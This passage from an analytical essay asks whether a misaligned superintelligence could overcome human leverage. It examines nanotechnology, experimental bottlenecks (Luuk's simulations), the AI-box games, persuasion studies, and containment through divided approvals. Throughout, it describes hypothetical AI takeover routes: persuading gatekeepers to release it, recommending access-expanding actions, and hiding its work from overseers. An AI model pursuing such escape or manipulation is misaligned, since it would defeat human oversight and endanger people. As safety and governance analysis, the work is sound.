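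Chai's two figures suggest that failures cluster by target. If every design had an independent 16% chance of success, 20 designs would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. Since half the targets had no successes, the program must have made errors on some targets that affected all its designs for them. An AI that ordered many versions of a part to make up for uncertainty would face the same problem.

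Even so, these results make Yudkowsky's first step look much more realistic than it did in 2008. But a binder only has to stick to something, whereas a molecular factory needs many parts that fit together and move in the right order. If it needed ten new parts, each with an independent 50% chance of working as designed, the chance that all ten would work would be about one in a thousand. The AI could greatly improve those odds by making several versions of each part and testing which ones work, but then it would be doing experiments.

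Drexler is enthusiastic about these advances. He planned from the start to reach his machines through protein design, and he says in his later essay that AI has removed the obstacle that held this path up for 40 years. He adds that several more generations of materials and devices are needed to get from designed proteins to the factories he wants.

### Possible, but not necessarily at the first attempt

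Living cells prove that some molecular factories can exist, and protein design shows that computation can produce some working parts. Neither shows that a mind could design a complete new factory that works the first time. The only known examples evolved through billions of years of trial and error.

Even a correct design can fail during assembly. The National Research Council notes that when parts assemble themselves in a fluid, nothing corrects errors, so the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. If each part has a 99.9% chance of going into place correctly, about 37% of machines with 1,000 parts will be free of errors. With 10,000 parts, the share falls to about one in 22,000. Cells limit such errors by checking and repairing what they build, so the AI would probably have to design the checking and repair as well.

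Kokotajlo, who wrote about the conquistadors, thinks titotal asked the wrong question. In a comment on titotal's essay, he grants that ordinary human science probably wouldn't reach nanotechnology soon, but asks what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. His "wild" guess is a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory and a 5% chance of one made from diamond-like material. He argues that nobody in the nineteenth century could have explained how to build the inventions of the twentieth, though some, such as aeroplanes, were predictable.

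titotal agrees that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is very likely possible, but gives a diamond version a chance of 10% at most. He expects experiments to be the limiting factor. An AI that hired people to run a laboratory would have to go at their pace, while one that wanted to do without them would first need people to build an automated laboratory. Either way, someone might notice. Kokotajlo replies that people who simply carried out instructions needn't slow the AI down, and that it might set up an automated laboratory in a year or two.

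His reply assumes a million superintelligences served by an obedient nation, and he says explicitly that they wouldn't have to work in secret. The original scenario has only one AI with an internet connection and an unwitting helper. An AI that already had a nation's support would have overcome much of the human leverage before it designed anything. Yudkowsky and Soares stay closer to the original scenario. They accept that some testing would be needed but don't expect it to take long, because they regard the problem as mostly one of thinking.

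### How much depends on the example

titotal says in the LessWrong discussion of the essay that he was investigating one proposed method and never claimed to have debunked the risk from AI as a whole. His objections hardly affect the weak conclusion, that humans can't be confident of keeping their leverage, because he doesn't claim that nanotechnology is impossible.

How much the failure of nanotechnology would weaken the strong conclusion depends on what else a person believes. Suppose someone gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of defeating human leverage and all other routes together an independent 20% chance. The total is 60%, and it drops to 20% if nanotechnology fails. For someone who gives nanotechnology the same 50% but the other routes 95%, the total drops only from 97.5% to 95%. Yudkowsky and Soares are in the second position when they say nanotechnology is not critical, so they need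 separate reasons for giving the other routes a high probability. Saying that a superintelligence would find another way isn't enough, because one could say the same after any plan failed, even an absurd one.

If molecular nanotechnology fails only because carbon sticks to the wrong tool, other technologies are as likely as before. But if it fails because new machines of every kind need many rounds of testing, that testing would also delay most other inventions, though not a plan that relied on persuasion or existing weapons.

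The most humans can keep is 1 − *p* + *c* + *g*. Most routes to victory mainly raise *p*, the AI's chance of winning. A factory built with nanotechnology that copied itself from sunlight and air could also reduce *c*, the AI's losses from fighting, by quickly replacing whatever humans destroyed, and *g*, the value of human help, by doing the work itself. Suppose an AI without nanotechnology has a 90% chance of winning, would lose 0.1 in the fight, and could gain 0.5 from human cooperation. Humans could then keep as much as 0.7. If nanotechnology raised *p* to 0.99, cut *c* to 0.01 and made human help worthless, they could keep at most 0.02.

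## A simulated research programme: how far testing time limits intelligence

titotal and Kokotajlo disagree about nanotechnology largely because they disagree about how long the testing would take. The same question arises for any plan that depends on new facts about the physical world. A superintelligence might have the right idea on its first day and still have to wait weeks for cells to grow or for a part to wear out. This limit on the speed of progress, which holds however good the ideas are, is the experimental bottleneck.

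*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives the most exact account of how testing time limits intelligence, with a formula for how much intelligence can speed up research and 3,000 simulated research programmes. Hendrik Luuk works at the drug company Pfizer, where this bottleneck is familiar. He cites an estimate that about 10³³ molecules might be worth trying as drugs. A promising one takes days or weeks to make, weeks or months to test for toxicity, and years to put through clinical trials.

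### Choosing what to test

Luuk defines intelligence while holding knowledge fixed, because people often confuse them. Two systems get the same information and the same computing budget, and each proposes a ranked list of hypotheses. The system whose hypotheses do better in an agreed test is the more intelligent one. Under this definition, a system that reads a secret document or runs an experiment becomes more capable but not more intelligent.

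In Luuk's model, an agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* are productive, meaning that the agent gains something by confirming them. With probability *b* the agent picks the best hypothesis in the pool, which is sure to be productive. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its chance of a productive pick is therefore

*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*

Every test takes the same time *t*, whoever orders it, so the agent waits on average *t* divided by this chance for each success. When we compare two agents, *t* cancels out. An agent with intelligence *b*₁ is faster than one with intelligence *b*₂ by a factor of

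[*b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*r*] / [*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*r*]

If every hypothesis is productive, the factor is 1, because both agents always pick a productive one. As productive hypotheses become rarer, random picks succeed less often and the factor approaches its upper limit, *b*₁/*b*₂. For agents with *b* at 0.9 and 0.1, that limit is 9. The smarter agent is 1.7 times faster when half the hypotheses are productive, 4.8 times when one in ten is, and 8.3 times when one in a hundred is.

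Suppose a new weapon requires 20 discoveries, each of which builds on the last. Each test takes 30 days, and one hypothesis in a hundred is productive. The agent with *b* = 0.9 needs 20 × 30 / 0.901 days, or about 666 days. The agent with *b* = 0.1 needs 20 × 30 / 0.109 days, or about 5,500 days (fifteen years). An agent that always chose a productive hypothesis would still need 600 days.

Luuk is answering people who expect a superintelligence to take over within minutes, days or a few weeks, and 666 days is far longer than that. But premise 4, the claim that some option would defeat human leverage and that the AI could carry it out, includes no deadline. The AI only has to finish in the time it has, which depends on whether anyone notices. If people had a 5% chance each month of discovering the programme, the smarter agent would finish unnoticed about a third of the time, and the other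 agent less than once in 10,000 attempts. The bottleneck therefore helps humans by giving them time to notice, but it helps little if nobody is checking what the laboratories are doing.

### The six scenarios

Luuk's simulations add some features of real research. Each run has 100 genuine hypotheses and, in most scenarios, many duds that can never help. The value of one hypothesis can depend on others, and some become testable only after the agent confirms earlier ones. The agent never repeats a test, and the run ends when no testable genuine hypothesis remains.

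The agent starts with 70% of the useful facts in two scenarios and 10% in the other four. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. Two scenarios contain ten "chokepoints", hypotheses that the agent can test only with authorisation. Needing authorisation makes a digital test take 20 times as long and a physical test five times as long. The table gives the average time the agents took to make all the gains they could.

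| Scenario | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.9 | Perfect chooser | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most facts known, three duds per genuine hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital research, nine duds per genuine hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| The same with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical research, nine duds per genuine hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
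| The same with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Luuk thinks the first two rows pose a dilemma for believers in a fast takeover. Without duds, the smarter agent is less than twice as fast, since even a poor chooser soon finds something that works. With duds, it is 7.5 times as fast, but only because the other agent wastes so much time, and the smarter agent also gets slightly slower. Intelligence gives a large advantage only where most ideas fail, and in the physical world an agent searching among such ideas must also wait for test results.

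This is a good objection to a takeover within weeks. It is less reassuring if an AI researches an attack while humans research a defence, because an AI that works nine times faster has a large advantage even if both take years.

A perfect chooser took 902 units of time in physical research and 9.4 in digital research. This gap mostly comes from the assumed length of each test. The agents confirmed only about 9 to 12 hypotheses per run on average, and nine tests take about 900 units if each takes 100, but about nine if each takes one.

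Luuk also reports that chokepoints slow the smarter agent by a larger factor. In digital research they made it take 4.9 times as long, but the agent with *b* = 0.1 only 1.6 times as long. The smarter agent puts off the long tests and rushes through the short ones, so it spends most of its time waiting for permission. However, the chokepoints delayed the smarter agent by only 41 units of time, compared with 56 for the other. The length of the delay is what matters to people who want time to react, and chokepoints delay a superintelligence no longer than they delay a less intelligent agent.

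### Where the ceiling comes from

Since *b* is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so in the model no agent can be more than 1/*b*₂ times faster than an agent with intelligence *b*₂. The maximum speed-up over human scientists therefore depends on the value of *b* assigned to them. Luuk calls 0.1 "regular", but he doesn't derive it from data. A value of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2, while a value of 0.001 would raise the limit to 1,000.

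Luuk finds that a perfect chooser is only 2% to 12% faster than the agent with *b* = 0.9, and infers that more sophisticated thinking would add little. But in his model, intelligence affects only the choice of hypotheses. A real researcher could also run many tests at once, design better tests, learn from earlier results or settle a question by reasoning.

Parallel testing helps agents that choose poorly the most. If the agent with *b* = 0.1 in the earlier example could run ten independent tests at a time, its chance of at least one success per round would rise from 11% to 68%. It would finish in about 880 days instead of 5,500, not far behind a superintelligence with one laboratory. Yet no number of laboratories could bring the time below 600 days, because each discovery has to wait for the one before it. Luuk makes the same point in reply to the objection that tests can be run in parallel,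 and adds that running many experiments takes money and permissions, which humans can withhold. Since humans own the laboratories, they could use parallel testing to make up for some of their disadvantage.

Better tests are a more serious problem for the ceiling. Suppose the smarter agent first uses five successful tests to develop a method that cuts testing time from 30 days to three. In total, it needs (5 × 30 + 20 × 3) / 0.901 days, or about 233, which makes it nearly 24 times faster than an agent with *b* = 0.1 that keeps using the old method. Luuk replies that a new method is itself a hypothesis that someone has to test. The example includes the time for those tests, and the agent still exceeds the ninefold ceiling. He acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out.

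Every simulated test also gives a yes or no about one hypothesis, whereas a scientist can answer thousands of questions with one run of a gene sequencer. Luuk thinks richer results would make little difference, since a perfect chooser already uses close to the smallest possible number of tests. That is true only if each discovery needs its own test. The simulated agents' judgement also never improves. A confirmed hypothesis can make others testable, but *b* stays the same. A scientist who has seen twenty results usually has a better idea of what to try next.

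The remaining possibility is discovery by reasoning alone, which Luuk accepts in mathematics. But he points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. Until then, he says, the prediction wasn't knowledge. An agent may not need knowledge in this strict sense to carry out a plan, because it can act on a theory it merely thinks likely. The designers of the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima never tested a complete one beforehand. But they had spent years experimenting on its materials and components, so the example shows only that engineers can sometimes skip the final test.

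### When tests are fast, or unnecessary

If each test in the example took one minute instead of 30 days, the agent with *b* = 0.9 would make its 20 discoveries in about 22 minutes and the one with *b* = 0.1 in about three hours. The ninefold ceiling would still hold, but it would not protect anyone. Luuk accepts that purely digital activities, such as finding software flaws, breaking into networks and manipulating financial systems, are an exception. He recommends that designers "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or the approval of several people before a computer can do something critical.

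The bottleneck also disappears if the AI already has all the facts it needs. Luuk says everything then depends on whether it can turn what it knows into control over things that matter. He thinks separate approvals could slow that down, even if the AI were good at manipulating people or finding flaws.

Luuk concludes that governments and companies should restrict what AI systems can do and what they can find out, rather than how intelligent they are. He supports this with a formula for an agent's impact, *IKC* + *KC* + *C*, where *I*, *K* and *C* are scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control. Since *C* appears in every term, doubling an agent's control doubles its impact, while doubling its intelligence affects only the first term. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law. It can't be evidence that control matters most, because he built that assumption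 into it. The advice may still be sound, since an AI that can do nothing in the world can't do what premise 4 describes.

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster progress than Luuk's model suggests but also thinks that intelligence has limits. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He asks what would hold such a workforce back, just as an air force with plenty of pilots might run short of planes. He lists five things:

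- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and machines operate at their own pace;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where there are many theories but too few measurements to choose between them;
- the unpredictability of chaotic systems;
- human constraints such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei expects these limits to be tightest at the start. Over time, an intelligent system could find ways round many of them, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with quicker ones on cells. He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work first time.

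His figure is close to Luuk's ceiling, but he reaches it differently. He argues that a few breakthroughs drive most progress in biology, that the same small group of people often make them, and that many could have come earlier. Scientists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A cleverer reader of the existing literature might have seen this sooner.

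Amodei also thinks that most such discoveries are independent of each other, whereas Luuk stresses that new results build on old ones. In the earlier example, if the 20 discoveries formed four separate chains of five, a perfect chooser working on all four at once would need 150 days instead of 600. The number of discoveries therefore matters less than the length of the longest chain, which nobody can know in advance. *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response from the biology publisher Asimov Press, argues that AI will speed up biology, but that people must first make experiments easier and faster to run.

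Amodei's estimate assumes a system that respects the law and avoids harming people. A misaligned AI would face different limits. It could skip the approval process for a drug, but it would still have to wait for experiments on cells to finish. It would also have to hide its work or find people willing to help. While it needed human laboratory staff, their cooperation would be part of *g*, the value of human help, but they could use that cooperation to bargain only if they knew what they were working on.

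In a later interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted by commenters on the 2026 LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, Amodei said that intelligence has diminishing returns because in biology "at some level, you just have to try things". He contrasted the real world with chess and Go, where he thinks the ceiling is extremely high. But he went on to say that an AI that didn't have to care about humans might go to Mars and build its own society out of automated factories. So the limits he has in mind are partly limits on how fast AI can improve human society without harming it, and a misaligned AI might ignore those.

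Amodei does not treat diminishing returns as a reason to relax. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats his definition of powerful AI and says that systems at this level already raise concerns for civilisation. An AI could therefore be dangerous without being much more capable than the workforce of geniuses he describes.

### What existing data might contain

The usual reply to Amodei is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could learn from today's data, or from the number of experiments that laboratories can now run. One commenter on the LessWrong post calls it extremely overconfident to assume that the answer is close to human level. In another discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter doubts that anyone could confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks.

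This is a good defence of the weak conclusion that humans can't be confident of keeping their leverage. It doesn't establish the strong conclusion, because not knowing what the data contain is no evidence that they contain a way to win. As in the falling apple example, a recording may contain millions of bits without containing any that bear on a particular question.

A bolder reply is that the known laws of physics would fit on a postcard, and once scientists have them, experiments mostly save computation. Others object that the laws don't specify what the world contains, so a mind that knew all of physics would still have to find out what a dog is. The saved computation also matters, since exact calculations are impractical for all but the smallest molecules.

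The most plausible version of the reply is that a superintelligence would need some experiments, but perhaps far fewer than people do. Yudkowsky defends this in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), using the example of an AI that has to learn to control an octopus's body. It would need some practice, but it doesn't follow that it would need three decades rather than three days. Yudkowsky is right that needing some data doesn't mean needing a lot. But the AI would get feedback from the octopus's body every second. An AI that had to learn how a drug affects people over ten years couldn't learn it in three days.

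### Making a mind smarter, and using a smarter mind

When people say that intelligence has diminishing returns, they may mean that each round of research adds less to an AI's intelligence, or that each gain in intelligence adds less to what the AI can do. Either can be true without the other. An AI might become harder and harder to improve even though each small improvement had enormous effects, or engineers might easily build far smarter machines that achieved little more than the old ones.

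Sceptics of an intelligence explosion mostly argue that improvements will get harder, as Felten did using chess ratings. Luuk also cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who says in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that arguments for an explosion rely on poorly supported assumptions about accelerating growth.

How much redesigns can raise an AI's intelligence depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some measure of intelligence and each later one adds 80% as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50 points. If each redesign instead adds as much as the one before, only time and physics limit the total.

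Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet offers some evidence that returns don't fall so quickly. He infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years that the returns to brain size were increasing. But this covers only the range up to human intelligence, and AI designers need to know what happens above it. He also points out that the world economy has kept growing exponentially because people found ways round shortages that could have stopped it.

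He then imagines that AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology. He expects them to make progress perhaps 50 times faster. If thinking takes up a share *s* of the time a project needs and becomes *k* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

For *k* = 1,000 to make the project 50 times faster, thinking would have to take up about 98% of the time. If it took up half, the project could never go more than twice as fast. Yudkowsky's guess is therefore optimistic if researchers keep waiting for the same computer runs. But he assumes they would switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner.

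Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Companies also spent far more on computing over those years, so we can't infer from this progress how much each unit of effort achieved.

None of this settles whether premise 4 is true. If Thorstad is right, a superintelligence may arrive later or never. But the argument about leverage starts from the assumption that one exists, so the more important question is what it could do with its intelligence.

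Yudkowsky's best reply is to compare humans with chimpanzees. If a smarter mind could achieve little more in the same world, it would be hard to explain why humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. Chollet has a good answer, which is that people 10,000 years ago were as clever as we are and had no rockets. Human intelligence made the difference only after many generations had built up knowledge and tools. The comparison shows that greater intelligence can eventually make an immense difference, but not that it does so quickly. A superintelligence would start with the knowledge people have written down, so it wouldn't need another 10,000 years, but it might still need time to discover what nobody knows yet.

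Small improvements in the reliability of each step can also matter more than they seem to. The 20-step plan discussed earlier has about a 12% chance of success if each step works 90% of the time. The chance rises to 82% at 99% per step and 98% at 99.9%. The gain per step shrinks from nine percentage points to less than one, but the second gain still adds about 16 points to the chance that the whole plan works first time. These figures assume that better thinking can make each step more reliable. If a step fails because of a fact that only an experiment could reveal, a smarter agent would be no less likely to fail.

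Even when returns to intelligence diminish, they may do so too late to protect humans. Yudkowsky calls the opposite assumption "bounded, therefore harmless", and notes that a supernova isn't infinitely hot but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit. A limit protects humans' bargaining power only if it lies below what the AI needs to win, and neither Luuk nor Amodei shows that it does.

### Mathematics and laboratory biology

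Luuk's model allows very fast progress in subjects like mathematics, because a system can try an argument, find the mistake and try again without waiting for anything outside the computer. The people who train such systems can also check millions of answers automatically. Luuk adds that a theorem gives nobody power over the physical world until someone builds something with it.

A discovery in biology can be harder to interpret. Suppose an AI system helped to find a new enzyme, but a research group had already studied the enzyme for four years and shared its findings with the system. The discovery would then be weak evidence of how quickly an AI could have made it alone. In Luuk's terms, those findings would be part of the knowledge the system started with, and any contribution of its intelligence would be in addition to them. To measure that contribution, someone would have to give the same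 findings to other biologists and see how far they got and how quickly.

Such a case would still be compatible with Amodei's optimism, because laboratories around the world hold findings that nobody has fully used, and an AI with access to them could skip the years of work behind them. For questions that no laboratory has studied, the AI would have to run the experiments itself or get people to run them, and those people would have bargaining power. The research group in the example would lose that kind of bargaining power as soon as it shared its findings.

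## The AI-box experiments and measured persuasion

In Luuk's simulations, waiting for permission slowed down even a very intelligent agent. But permission is a barrier only if the people who give it can refuse. Any AI contained by a human gatekeeper could get out, without a laboratory or new physics, if it could persuade the gatekeeper to release it. In the formula for leverage, a gatekeeper who gives in raises *p*, the AI's chance of winning.

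People who favour this kind of containment often can't imagine any words that would make them let the AI out. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test them by playing the AI while they played the gatekeeper. The two would talk by text for at least two hours.

### The games since 2002

He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He promised them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in, and both let him out. They had agreed beforehand only on the minimum time and on secrecy, so Yudkowsky afterwards wrote fuller rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the game:

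- The AI player may say anything, true or false, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI deliberately. Typing the words by mistake doesn't count, and neither does accepting a gift that a real AI could use to escape, such as the blueprint of a machine.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may resist in any way, including by being illogical or dropping out of character.
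- The gatekeeper decides alone, without a committee or advice from real friends.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the result, unless both agree.

The secrecy was meant to stop readers from looking at the losing gatekeeper's conversation and deciding that they would have held out.

In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games. By then people were offering to pay him thousands of dollars if he could get out of the box. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won one game and lost the next two. He stopped because he disliked what losing did to him. In all, he won three of five games, and he says he used no clever trick.

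According to the AI Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Justin Corwin also played the AI 26 times, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. Like Yudkowsky, he won many of his games but not all. Tuxedage reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. The titles of Tuxedage's other posts record three defeats. Tuxedage thought that only Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had ever won as the AI, and called such wins the exception. Corwin's wins don't fit that claim, so nobody seems to have kept a full count.

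Most players have kept their transcripts private, but pinkgothic (2015) published the details of a game in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*. A reader responded much as Yudkowsky had predicted, saying that anyone worried about the AI's intentions would never do what this gatekeeper did.

### What the games can show

Yudkowsky rightly calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. He won both of the low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes ones, which might mean that people resist better when they have something to lose, but might also be luck. If three wins were distributed at random over five games, both low-stakes games would be wins 30% of the time.

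The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who recommended boxing an AI and couldn't imagine how even a superhuman one would persuade them. Such opponents were confident, but they also took his ideas seriously enough to spend an evening on them. Someone with no interest in the subject might be harder to engage, or might give in sooner out of boredom.

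It's unclear whether the games overstate or understate how well gatekeepers would resist a real superintelligence. A human playing the AI is presumably far less persuasive than a superintelligence would be, but a gatekeeper who gives in during the game loses at most some money and releases no dangerous machine. One man who let Yudkowsky out later said he still supported boxing, so whatever moved him during the game hadn't changed his mind about boxing a real AI.

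Tuxedage's defeated gatekeeper, who plays as SoundLogic, also disowned the decision after thinking it over. In a real case, such a change of heart might come too late, because the gatekeeper only has to be persuaded for as long as it takes to open the channel.

The AI-box games show that text can persuade someone who has firmly resolved to say no, since a single honest win is enough to establish that. They can't show how often a trained official would give way.

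### AI systems against expert persuaders

Researchers no longer need a human to play the AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. The software then matched them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. They rated their agreement again after the conversation, which typically took 14 minutes and six exchanges. For comparison, others chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

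To find strong human persuaders, the researchers ran a separate tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to persuade people, and selected roughly the best tenth. They also hired debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement, compared with the unrelated chat.

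| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best of the persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
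| AI systems | 6 models | An instruction to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

No individual human did better than the AI average, and the best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

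These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

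### Why the AI systems won

The AI systems won mostly by writing more. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to do it, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write at human length and speed, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

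An earlier paper also led by Hackenburg, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), similarly found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. Schoenegger and colleagues, in *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why* (2026), instead linked an AI's advantage to its use of emphatic words. That explanation did not hold in the new experiments, where the AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

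Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

This is fairly good news for containment. The AI systems were no more persuasive than the best humans when held to the same length and speed, and a gatekeeper can limit both. However, those limits wouldn't help against an AI that was much more persuasive per word, and nobody has tested such a system.

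### From an opinion to a release

Shifting opinion on a policy question by 13 points is much less than getting an official to break a rule she is there to enforce. The participants had no duty to resist, lost nothing by changing their minds, and had not been warned that their partner might be dangerous. People who already knew more about an issue were also somewhat harder for the AI to move. It beat the human persuaders by 5.4 points among the better informed and by 7.0 among the less informed.

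The ability to change people's opinions may not be the relevant skill. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study from earlier in 2026 by several of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. It found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information, which work best for changing attitudes, worked less well for getting people to act. The donation experiment shows that a different instruction can produce action, but giving away part of a £1 windfall is very easy.

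Knowing that the other party is an AI may not protect the official much. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But a label only identifies the author, and an official has a better defence if they have also been told that the AI wants to escape and that any argument for release is a reason for suspicion.

Other differences would favour the AI. It might talk to the same person every day for a year, rather than for 14 minutes, and learn what she cares about. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. If several officials could each let the AI out, it would also need to persuade only the most persuadable of them, rather than the average one.

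Ignoring everything an AI writes is safe, but it makes running the AI pointless. If people want its help with medicine or engineering, somebody has to read its advice and sometimes act on it. Instead of asking for its freedom, a misaligned AI could recommend something that sounded sensible but also gave it more access, and the official who approved it would believe she was doing her duty. Yudkowsky's rules exclude this kind of win, so in this respect the games were harder for the AI than reality would be.

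### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

There is probably a limit to how much AI systems can persuade people by making more claims, because people read slowly. Removing the limits on the slowed AI systems tripled the number of claims they made and added 4.2 points to their effect. If each further tripling added about as much, the next four points would take well over 100 claims per conversation. The AI systems already wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three times as many words would take about 24 minutes, longer than most of the conversations lasted.

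This is a ceiling for only one method, and a superintelligence could still find a better argument or understand a particular person better. Champion debaters moved people only 3.6 points further than random workers did. That might mean that a single conversation can do little to change anyone's opinions, however skilled the persuader. But it might also mean that all humans are close together near the bottom of a long scale of persuasive skill, as human chess players seem to be compared with the best programs.

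AI systems have recently become more persuasive, so today's results may not be the limit. A 2023 review cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were on average no more persuasive than humans. Three years later, AI systems were beating world champions at debating, though largely because they typed faster.

A determined refusal could also limit what persuasion can achieve. If the official decides in advance that no argument will count, the quality of the argument doesn't matter. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to play this way and adds that by default they should win. The decision is hard to keep when the AI offers a seemingly good and possibly true reason to make an exception, for example that people will die unless it gets access to a hospital's computers.

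### Advice from other AI systems

An official could have a second AI read everything the first one wrote and point out errors and missing counterarguments. The experiments give some reason to think this would help, because people failed to notice false claims, many of which a fact-checking program could catch. If the volume of claims persuades people, a second AI that writes just as fast could supply as many claims on the other side. Coaching humans was much less promising. Debaters who had studied the AI that beat them improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

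But accurate claims persuaded people about as well as inaccurate ones, so an AI could mislead an official by choosing which true statements to make. The adviser would then have to notice what the AI had left out, which is harder than checking what it said. An adviser much less intelligent than the superintelligence might miss the point of a plan, just as the Go commentators missed the point of AlphaGo's move. An equally intelligent adviser would be a better match, but its developers would have to know that it wasn't misaligned too. If they knew how to build a trustworthy superintelligence, they would have less need to contain the other one.

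So advisers would help most while the gap in ability was small. But the AI could try to persuade the advisers as well as the official.

### Dividing the authority to say yes

Luuk would counter a persuasive AI by dividing the authority it needs. One person would propose an action, another would approve it through a separate channel, and a third would hold a physical key, so persuading only one of them would achieve nothing. The AI-box games don't test this, since their rules require one gatekeeper with sole power to decide. Yudkowsky suggested a future variant with a committee but didn't have time to run it.

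How much the division helps depends on whether the officials fail independently. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of persuading any one official, which was Yudkowsky's success rate. If three officials must all agree and each judges independently, its chance is 0.6³, or about 22%. With five it is about 8%. If any one of three officials can release the AI alone, its chance rises to 94%. If the same argument convinces either everybody or nobody, the chance stays at 60% however many officials there are.

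Real officials would fall between these cases. They would have similar training and read similar reports, perhaps ones the AI helped write. In the experiments, the AI systems kept their lead on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, which suggests that people's resistance varies less than a designer would like. The officials should therefore have different backgrounds and sources of information, and the AI shouldn't be able to talk to all of them.

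The number of requests the AI may make also matters. If each request has an 8% chance of getting past all five independent officials, at least one of ten requests would succeed more than half the time. Luuk notes that more attempts can defeat a weak system sooner, and he recommends limits on how much authority anyone can delegate. An AI might instead persuade the officials' employer that five approvals are too slow. Luuk expects commercial pressure to erode such safeguards, and that pressure exists even if the AI never mentions the subject.

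### Whether every complex system has a fatal flaw

People who distrust all containment often assume that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence will find it. A persuadable official would be only one such flaw. Luuk concedes that if this assumption is true, restricting what an AI can do is ultimately futile, and safety depends entirely on giving it the right goals.

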